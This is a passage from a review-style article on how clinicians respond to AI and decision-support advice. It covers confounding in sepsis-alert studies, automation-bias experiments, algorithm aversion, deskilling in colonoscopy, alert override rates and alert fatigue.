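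Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it cannot show what would have happened without one. It compares quick answers with slow ones, but clinicians answer quickly when the case is clear and the ward is calm, and both may also improve the patient's chances. Statisticians call this confounding, meaning that a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome.

Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis trigger an alert. Half have an obvious infection and 10% of them die. The other half have vague symptoms and 20% of them die. Clinicians quickly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the vague ones.

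| | Obvious cases | Vague cases | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer | 400 | 200 | 40 + 40 = 80 | 13.3% |
| Slow answer | 100 | 300 | 10 + 60 = 70 | 17.5% |

Answering the alert quickly saves nobody in this example, since each kind of patient has the same risk of death either way. Yet mortality is 4.2 percentage points lower in the quick group, a larger gap than in the TREWS study. The TREWS researchers adjusted for differences between their patients, which helps if the record contains the relevant facts. Records usually include blood pressure and test results, but rarely how clear the diagnosis looked to the doctor or how busy the ward was that night. Confounding can also hide a real benefit, because clinicians may hurry most for patients who are visibly dying. Taj and colleagues rated the study at serious risk of bias because of confounding. A randomized comparison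 avoids the problem by counting every patient assigned to the alert, however clinicians responded.

Pooling many studies does not remove bias in the individual studies. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* reports a 22% lower risk of death with electronic alerts. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* reports a 29% lower risk, based on 36 studies up to 2021, only six of which were randomized. Its method starts with the non-randomized results and updates them with the randomized ones, so any bias in the non-randomized results carries over into the final estimate.

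Kidney alerts show how misleading non-randomized studies can be. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* lists ten earlier non-randomized studies, seven of which reported better patient outcomes, and three randomized trials, whose results suggested less benefit and possibly some harm. Randomized evidence for sepsis alerts is more favorable, but the 15% reduction in SCREEN is about half the pooled 29%.

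## When clinicians follow wrong advice

A trial that compares average outcomes cannot show what clinicians do when a score is wrong. Warnings may help the patients they correctly identify and harm others whose doctors believe a wrong score, but the average shows only the net effect. To study how clinicians respond to wrong advice, researchers must know which advice is wrong, so they mostly use written cases and stored images with known answers.

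### Acting on false advice and missing what goes unflagged

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a clinician acts on wrong advice, for example by giving antibiotics after a false sepsis alert. In an omission error, a clinician misses a problem that the software failed to flag. Omission errors are harder to measure, because the clinician might have missed the problem anyway. To detect them, researchers need a comparison group that works without the software.

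*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports an experiment in which correct decision support reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% compared with no support, and incorrect support increased them by 86.6%. When the software gave no alert for a dangerous prescription, participants missed 28.7% more of the errors than those who had no software. The researchers rated most of the missed errors as serious and some as potentially lethal. People who expect a warning apparently check less carefully, so an alert system can be worse than none for the patients it misses.

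Participants also made commission errors by acting on false alerts. They made 13.5% more omission errors than commission errors, but the difference was statistically clear in only one of three conditions, simple prescribing with interruptions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that clinicians are more prone to one kind of error than the other.

### How experiments isolate the bias

The simplest way to measure how much wrong advice misleads clinicians is to compare their accuracy when the advice is right and when it is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians reached the correct diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the software suggested it and 40.0% of the time when the software was wrong. Such a gap can overstate the effect of wrong advice, because software tends to make mistakes on difficult cases, which clinicians would often get wrong without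 it. Correct advice also widens the gap by raising accuracy when the software is right.

Researchers can measure the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice separately if clinicians also assess the same cases without advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants interpreted radiographs before and after they saw an AI's output. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. The fall accounts for about a quarter of the roughly 18-point difference between these two changes.

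In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. Researchers often leave such a gap because memory of the first reading can affect the second. In half the cases, the software had marked at least one aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there.

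A stricter method counts only cases in which the clinician first answers correctly alone, then sees wrong advice and gives a wrong answer. Researchers call this a negative consultation. The count leaves out cases the clinician would have got wrong anyway. It also leaves out omission errors, unless the researchers treat the absence of an alert as advice.

### Biased models and the failure of explanations

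An early large trial, published in JAMA in 2023, tested clinicians on cases without advice, with sound advice and with biased advice. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read short written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

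Without advice, the clinicians were correct about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers also deliberately trained biased models, one of which gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, to about 62%. At these rates, clinicians would do better without a model if more than about one case in five came with biased advice.

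The researchers also tested whether an explanation would help clinicians notice the bias. Half the clinicians saw a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had based its answer on. With a biased model, the heatmap could highlight something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as an elderly patient's low bone density. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic visible so clinicians can review it.

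The heatmaps gave little protection against a biased model. Clinicians who saw them lost 9.1 points, compared with 11.3 for those who didn't. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. But to catch an error with a heatmap, a clinician has to understand what the colours mean and recognise that the highlighted area is the wrong place to look.

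Other experiments with explanations have given mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice, including the JAMA trial. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. Explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice in three studies, but lowered their trust in it in two others. The effect probably depends largely on whether the explanation contains something the clinician can check against the patient.

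### Trained physicians and a flawed language model

Training clinicians to expect errors is another possible defence. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 Pakistani physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six vignettes.

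Physicians who received unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on a rubric for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their leading diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The scores appear to be averages over all six cases, so the difference on the three altered cases was probably about twice as large.

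The result does not depend on how often ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, makes mistakes, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. But no group worked without advice, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. Some of the 14-point difference may reflect the correct advice that the second group did not get on three cases, rather than harm from the errors. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without removing it.

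### How far wrong advice shifts an estimate

Wrong advice can influence clinicians even when they don't adopt it outright. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured this partial influence in 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working detection model that was accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

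The percentage of tumour cells matters because some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% and can miss mutations below that. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of this threshold. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and turned a right answer into a wrong one in 38. These 38 negative consultations are about 7% of all assisted estimates, within the 6 to 11% range that earlier research found in other fields.

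That 7% probably understates how susceptible the experts were to wrong advice. The 560 estimates include those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, and none of these could become a negative consultation. If, for example, the AI had been wrong in a quarter of the cases and the experts had been right without it in 80% of those, only 112 estimates could have become negative consultations, and the rate would be 34%. However, an expert whose estimate was close to 25% might have moved to the other side of that threshold on a second look, even without the AI. The experiment had no second unaided reading to measure how often that happens.

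The AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the true percentage on average, cutting the error from 13.6 to 11.7 points when they had unlimited time and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had to hurry. A hospital that looked only at average error would approve of this tool, even though experts who moved their estimates across the 25% line to follow its advice were wrong more often than right.

The experiment also measured anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has been shown. Researchers often express it as the weight of advice:

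weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If a pathologist estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. If the true figure is 20%, this compromise has moved a correct answer to the wrong side of the 25% line. An expert can therefore make a commission error while giving their own judgement as much weight as the software's.

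A regression across all the estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's own first figure and 0.44 to the AI's. Giving the AI that much weight can be reasonable, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates usually reduces the error. Worryingly, though, the experts could only partly tell good advice from bad, so poor advice had less influence on them but still had some.

### Experience, time pressure, confidence and order

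Experienced clinicians are usually less affected by wrong advice. The largest losses occurred in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories after seeing suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

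| Radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists lost 37 points, far more than clinicians in the JAMA trial lost with a biased model, partly because the 37-point drop is measured against performance with correct advice rather than with no advice. The early run of correct suggestions may also have made the radiologists less suspicious than they would be of an unfamiliar tool.

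Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that more experienced experts moved less towards the AI. In the radiograph experiment, students lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, twice the loss among all participants. But in Jackson and colleagues' review, only five of the ten studies that related expertise to clinicians' decisions found that experts agreed with the AI less often. The other five found no clear relationship. Experts' general scepticism can also make them reject good advice. Nine studies found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally, six found a larger gain for non-experts and two a larger gain for experts.

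Time pressure seems to increase reliance on the AI. In half of the pathology readings, a 10-second countdown ran on the screen, and the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Negative consultations occurred in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition, but their average error was 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as a more severe form of the bias. Chance could also explain the difference, because there were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely.

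Relying more on advice under pressure can also help. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which a time limit made clinicians less accurate when they worked alone but not when they had AI advice. A hurried doctor may be right to rely on a good tool, but has less time to discover when it is wrong.

Two studies in the review found that clinicians who are unsure of their own answer are more likely to switch to the AI's, and Rosbach and colleagues found weak evidence of the same pattern. But experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. It is unclear from the experiment whether confidence led them to agree with the software or agreement made them more confident. In the autism study, clinicians reported more confidence with the software switched on, whether or not it was right, although the increase fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.058). If the effect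 is real, clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to whether they should follow the advice.

Jackson and colleagues found only one study that compared showing clinicians the AI's recommendation before and after they made their own judgement. Its clinicians performed better when they saw the recommendation first. Judging first may still help clinicians resist wrong advice, because early advice may simply have more influence, which raises average accuracy if the advice is mostly right and would lower it if the advice were mostly wrong. In another study, clinicians agreed with the AI more often when its output was worded as an instruction than when it described the patient neutrally, so directive wording may strengthen the effect of both good and bad advice.

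### Good advice that clinicians ignore

Clinicians also give good advice too little weight. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to diagnose vignettes with or without access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

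The physicians therefore gained almost nothing from a tool that outperformed them on these cases. Distrust may be one reason. Another may be that they had to decide what to ask the model and how much of its answer to read, so some may never have seen its best reasoning. The pattern extends beyond language models. Medical Economics reports on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of a physician and an AI did no better than the AI alone. It attributes part of the problem to algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a program's advice even after learning that the program is more accurate, which it describes as strongest among highly trained experts.

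Patients can lose out when clinicians reject recommendations that conflict with their own first judgement. Jackson and colleagues cite two trials in real hospitals, one on preventing blood clots in children and the other on emergency triage, where clinicians did this and outcomes did not change. Patients may also have lost out at the Swiss rehabilitation clinic, where doctors mostly disregarded the advice to choose a less intensive programme, although nobody knows whether that advice was right.

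The same group of clinicians can both overuse and underuse advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. It contrasts this with an experiment by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI, though more when it was right. Dermatologists can check the advice against the skin image, while a nurse reading a short vignette has little information besides the advice.

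*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, an experiment on middle-ear infection, measured both automation bias and the tendency to keep one's own wrong answer despite good advice in the same people. The ratio for automation bias, where a value above 1 means that the AI misled clinicians towards the wrong diagnosis, fell from 1.4 among medical students to 0.9 among clinicians with at least 11 years of experience. The ratio for keeping a wrong answer fell from 1.1 to 0.68. On this task, the most experienced clinicians were better than students at both resisting wrong advice and accepting right advice, so they were not discounting all advice.

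### From diagnosis to prognosis

The main weakness of this evidence is that most of it concerns diagnosis rather than risk assessment and comes from outside real clinical settings. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 36 tested diagnosis and only three tested triage or risk assessment. Only two took place in real clinical settings, and twelve used a simulated AI whose answers the researchers had chosen. Clinicians responding to a vignette can't examine the patient or ask a colleague, and their decisions have no consequences.

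Advice in experiments is also wrong at a different rate than on a ward, usually between a third and a half of the time. At a positive predictive value of 29%, as in the earlier sepsis example, most alerts are false, and staff soon learn this. They may be less inclined to believe an alert than a radiologist who has just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. However, most patients in that example have no alert, and clinicians have good reason to trust the absence of an alert because it is nearly always correct. Omission errors may therefore be the greater danger with a prognostic score, and researchers have studied them less in experiments.

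The bias is also harder to define for prognosis. Researchers can compare a pathologist's estimate with a count of the cells in the same image, but a predicted 30% risk of death is not wrong just because the patient lives. Nobody can tell from one patient whether 30% or 15% was the better estimate. Researchers can only judge predictions across many patients, so they cannot measure the bias in the usual way, by counting how often advice changes a clinician's right answer to a wrong one.

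*Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports a trial that tested prognosis on real patients. Eighty-nine anaesthetists and nurse anaesthetists, working remotely, reviewed the records of 5,071 surgical patients and predicted who would die within 30 days or develop acute kidney injury within a week. For some randomly chosen patients, they also saw a model's predictions.

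| Clinicians' predictions | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model on death (kappa) | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| AUC for death | 0.780 | 0.793 |
| Agreement with the model on kidney injury (kappa) | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| AUC for kidney injury | 0.688 | 0.734 |

Kappa measures agreement, allowing for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The clinicians' predictions moved clearly towards the model's but did not become clearly more accurate. Only 98 patients died, so the confidence interval for the change in AUC for death is wide (−0.070 to 0.097) and includes both a useful gain and a real loss. For kidney injury, the improvement was nearly significant (P = 0.06). The trial suggests that a score changes clinicians' predictions more reliably than it improves them. It did not deliberately include wrong predictions, so it cannot show how many of these the clinicians adopted.

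Clinicians may change their beliefs without changing treatment. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) asked 51 oncologists to estimate how long three fictional patients with advanced lung cancer would live, before and after seeing a prediction that supposedly came from an algorithm (*The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*). The share of accurate estimates rose from 54.9% to about 76%. But the oncologists were no more likely to recommend palliative care or a discussion of the patient's wishes; each rate changed by about one percentage point.

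The study counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 33% of the figure from a published prognostic index, adjusted after advice from specialists. The researchers had built the algorithm's predictions around the same figures, so an oncologist who copied the prediction would automatically be counted as accurate. Accuracy did not improve when the prediction showed only how the patient compared with the doctor's other patients and gave no number of months. The study is good evidence that oncologists move towards a number on the screen. This helps if the number is right, but they might have moved just as far towards a wrong one.

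### Field evidence and the loss of skill

Evidence from ordinary care is sparse, but some of it shows harm to patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms on which a computer had wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, even though they could look at the tracing themselves. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots. Clinicians have no comparable way to check a machine-learned risk of death, but a percentage leads to treatment less directly than the named diagnosis the computer printed.

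*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from a randomized trial in real clinics. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial shows little about how physicians would respond to a serious error, because it did not isolate cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

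Clinicians on a ward might learn a tool's weaknesses by seeing what happens to their patients. Jackson and colleagues found no study that gave clinicians feedback on their performance, and only one that followed their decisions over time. In the *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) experiments, physicians had trouble learning from outcomes that contradicted an AI's suggestions. They had much less information than they would about a real patient, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, so they may have assumed it was reliable. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on experience alone to correct misplaced trust.

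Long use could also weaken the skill a clinician needs to notice an error. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a Polish study of experienced endoscopists. After their centres introduced the software, the share of examinations without AI that found an adenoma (a polyp that can become cancer) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload over the same months could have contributed.

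Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers removed it.

| Examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm (Pedersen and colleagues) | Before | With AI | After |
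|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian study, the odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 1.03 for the inexperienced group (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34) and 0.93 for the experienced group (0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figures correspond to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just below both intervals. A loss of that size is therefore unlikely among the Norwegian endoscopists, though their study counted a different kind of finding and three of the inexperienced endoscopists performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

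The two studies may both be right, because the Polish researchers looked at unaided examinations while the endoscopists were still using AI for other patients, and the Norwegian researchers looked at examinations after the AI had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Or the experienced Norwegian endoscopists, who found no more polyps with the software than without it, may never have come to depend on it. Early exposure may even help some doctors. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better quality measures in later colonoscopies by trainees who had learned with AI, but their retrospective study included only six endoscopists.

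The colonoscopy studies cannot show how quickly nurses and doctors who come to rely on a score could lose the skill of recognising that a patient is about to deteriorate. Endoscopists practise spotting polyps many times a week, and they can see the polyp on the screen. The signs of deterioration are subtler, and clinicians find out whether they were right hours later, if at all. They could lose their skill more slowly or more quickly than endoscopists.

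## When clinicians override alerts

The experiments on automation bias suggest that clinicians give software too much weight, but hospital records seem to suggest that they give it too little. Prescribers at a large hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026). Overriding an alert means dismissing it or declining what it recommends. A rate that high could mean that prescribers had stopped reading the alerts or that nearly all of the alerts were wrong.

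### What counts as an override

In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an interruptive alert that appeared when primary care doctors opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. The alert had orders for a drug and a blood test already ticked. To continue, the doctor had to accept the alert, defer it to the next visit, or override it and give a reason.

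Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts and deferred another 14.6%. A hospital that counted deferrals as overrides would report an override rate of 74%. Doctors accepted the blood test in 28.2% of alerts, but they still had to sign the order and did so only about a third of the time. About one alert in eleven therefore led directly to a test.

Yet the alert changed treatment. Samal and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to see the alerts or not. Doctors assigned to see them placed orders in line with the recommendations for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% for the other doctors. Some doctors probably closed the window and acted later, from another part of the record. One wrote, "Never met him yet. This field is too early." The most common reason doctors gave for an override was that they would measure the blood pressure again, which is sensible when they have only just opened the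 chart.

The override rate also depends on which alerts a hospital counts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined six months of alerts at the Mayo Clinic, dividing overrides by the number of alerts users saw. Eleven of about 1,500 interruptive alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. The largest source was a reminder to check which medicines a patient takes at home. It often appeared because a doctor had opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. A hospital-wide average that includes this reminder is a poor guide to how doctors respond to a sepsis warning.

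Overrides can also rise without any change in the software or the staff. At the Mayo Clinic, overrides of an alert about infection precautions rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. The researchers found no fault in the alert's logic.

Repeated alerts inflate the override rate. Suppose a doctor receives a drug alert for each of 20 patients, accepts it for 10, and keeps the other 10 on the drug. If the alert reappears at each of those 10 patients' next four refills, the doctor will have accepted 10 alerts and overridden 50. The override rate is then 83%, although the doctor agreed with the software on half of the patients.

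*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that almost a third of a typical primary care clinician's drug alerts had already appeared for the same patient in the same year.

How often prescribers override an alert can depend heavily on what they already know about the patient's history. The clearest example is a gene-guided painkiller alert at Sanford Health, an American health system. Some people inherit an enzyme that breaks down ibuprofen and similar drugs slowly, which may increase side effects. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) reports that prescribers overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts for these patients, continuing the drug at the same dose. They overrode only 4% when the patient had no earlier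 prescription for one of these drugs, but 75% when the last prescription was less than 409 days old. The researchers chose the 409-day cut-off after looking at the data, so the exact number matters little.

### The range of 49% to 96%

Papers often state that clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts. Massmann and colleagues cite a 2014 review for this range, but the range comes from a 2006 review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*. Van der Sijs reprinted the 2006 review in a 2009 thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*.

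People quote the review's 49% to 96% range for override rates more broadly than the evidence supports. Only nine of its 17 papers gave override rates. Those nine appeared between 2000 and 2004, came mostly from teaching hospitals, and all concerned drug alerts. The 49% is the lowest rate in a five-year study of one kind of allergy alert, during which overrides became more common. The 96% is for alerts about medium-severity drug interactions in primary care, so neither figure is a hospital's average. The range also leaves out some of the review's lower figures, including 27% for serious overdose alerts in one hospital and 35% for drug interaction alerts in a Canadian study.

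Recent override rates vary at least as much. They include the 37% at Sanford and the 98.9% in Alabama. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports a 95% override rate for 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where inpatient prescribing generated more than three alerts per drug ordered.

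### Whether clinicians were right to override

Researchers judge overrides by reviewing patients' records. In one early study that van der Sijs describes, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of clinicians' decisions to override a valid alert. Three studies found that between 2.3% and 6% of overridden alerts preceded an adverse drug event. In two of these studies, researchers assessed whether accepting the alert could have prevented the event. In one, 0.8% of overrides led to a preventable event, and in the other none did. So most overrides do no detectable harm, but at a rate of 0.8%, a hospital that generates millions of alerts could still have many preventable injuries.

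Later research is less reassuring. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers judged 68.2% of them appropriate. The inappropriate ones exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. However, inappropriate overrides were probably more common in this sample than they are elsewhere, because it came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and the practices had already removed many unimportant alerts.

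Van der Sijs describes an early study of a New York hospital's alerts about drug doses for patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 68% of all the alerts and 48% of the correct ones. More than a third of the alerts were false, so the doctors must have overridden nearly all of those.

The Alabama prescribers seem to have made almost no distinction between alerts that were probably unnecessary and the rest. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the same drug before, which is a fairly good sign that the alert was unnecessary. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of these alerts and 98.8% of the others. They also overrode 98.5% of alerts where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Many of the other 30% may have been unnecessary too, because only about one in ten concerned the exact drug listed in the patient's allergy record. Still, if prescribers had read each alert, the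 override rates would probably have differed more.

The reasons prescribers record for overriding alerts are not very informative. In Alabama, they recorded "Interaction noted, will take precautions" for 42.8% of overrides. Physicians there told Masud and colleagues that they often expect a false alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option. At the two Saudi hospitals, 37.7% of overrides had no recorded reason.

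### Sepsis and deterioration alerts

Drug alerts usually follow fixed rules, and a prescriber can often check them against the patient's history. Machine-learned scores are harder to check. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed study of how clinicians respond to one. TREWS is the sepsis system whose effect on deaths researchers estimated by comparing patients whose alerts were answered quickly with those whose alerts were answered slowly.

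TREWS marks a patient with an icon in the record and does not interrupt anyone. Clinicians can ignore the icon or click on it to see why the patient's risk is high and record whether the patient has sepsis. Over two years at five hospitals, the software flagged 31,591 of 469,419 patient visits. Physicians and other clinicians who can prescribe recorded a judgement for 89% of the flagged visits, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the visits they judged and dismissed the alert in the other 62%.

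The researchers later worked out from the records which patients had sepsis, so their figures can be used to compare how clinicians responded to true and false alerts.

| Clinician's answer (calculated from Henry and colleagues) | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Dismissed | about 2,200 | about 15,400 | 17,599 |
| Total | about 7,600 | about 20,600 | 28,243 |

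Clinicians dismissed about 75% of the false alerts and 29% of the true ones, so their judgement added a good deal of information beyond the score. But the comparison may overstate their accuracy, because the researchers' definition of sepsis relies partly on test orders that show a doctor suspected infection. A clinician who believed an alert and ordered those tests made it more likely that the patient would later count as septic.

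About half of the patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed did not have sepsis by this definition. Some clinicians may have trusted the software too much, while others may have been reasonably cautious. The definition may also have missed real cases. Henry and colleagues did not measure unnecessary antibiotics and left over-reliance to later research. Two of the researchers and their university were entitled to income from licensing the system, which is another reason to want independent figures.

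Clinicians were more likely to dismiss a correct alert when the patient lacked typical symptoms of sepsis, was younger, or was severely ill in other ways. These dismissals are understandable, but an alert could be most useful for these patients, because a doctor is likely to recognize an obvious case without help. Clinicians also dismissed correct alerts more often in the evening and at night.

The 89% response rate is unusually high. Henry and colleagues report that clinicians typically respond to between 6% and 45% of decision support alerts. The opinion article *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites 13% for the Epic Sepsis Model at one large health system in 2023. These figures are only roughly comparable, because acknowledging an alert is different from recording a diagnosis. But alert quality probably explains part of the gap. About a quarter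 of the visits that TREWS flagged involved sepsis, while alerts from another widely used sepsis model, cited by Henry and colleagues, were correct only 2.4% of the time.

Wearable monitors track vital signs to detect deterioration, and their alarms have had similar problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of these alarms' effects and found mainly negative effects in 30. Staff in some hospitals ignored the alarms or deliberately switched them off.

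### What causes alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a decline in clinicians' attention to alerts after they have received many unhelpful ones. Researchers often infer it from a high override rate, although a clinician who correctly dismisses 95 false alerts out of 100 may be paying full attention. Ancker and colleagues tested possible causes of alert fatigue by analysing about 1.6 million alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received between 2010 and 2013. Most were reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening.

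The number of alerts seemed to affect whether clinicians accepted them. Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. These figures compare different clinicians, and those who receive more reminders may differ in other ways. Clinicians may also decline repeats because they have already considered and rejected the advice, rather than because of fatigue.

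Clinicians who saw more patients in a year accepted reminders about as often as those who saw fewer. This is weak evidence against workload as a cause of overrides, because a part-time doctor with few patients a year can still have very busy days. The TREWS study came closer to measuring pressure at the time of the alert. Clinicians were less likely to respond when their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours, but the number of new admissions made no clear difference. Henry and colleagues suggest that heavier workloads could still explain why clinicians dismissed more correct alerts in the evening and at night.

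Another theory is that people get used to an alert and stop noticing it. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found no steady decline in acceptance. They also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Clinicians who had recently used TREWS were more likely to respond to its alerts, though they may simply have been the ones who liked it.

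Low predictive value is hard to separate from alert volume, because lowering an alert's threshold usually produces more alerts and a larger share of false ones. Ancker and colleagues could not check a million alerts for accuracy, so they used repeats as a rough sign that an alert was uninformative. In the Sanford results, the painkiller alert interrupted prescribers every time, yet they accepted 96% of alerts about patients with no earlier prescription. General exhaustion with pop-ups cannot easily explain why they accepted the same alert much less often when the patient had taken the drug recently. Prescribers seem to have cared whether the alert gave them new information.

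The best-supported explanation is that clinicians stop responding to alerts that are rarely useful, and that having many alerts makes this worse. Some clinicians may feel no fatigue because they no longer expect anything from the alerts. One participant interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved".

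### How the same staff can override alerts and over-rely on software

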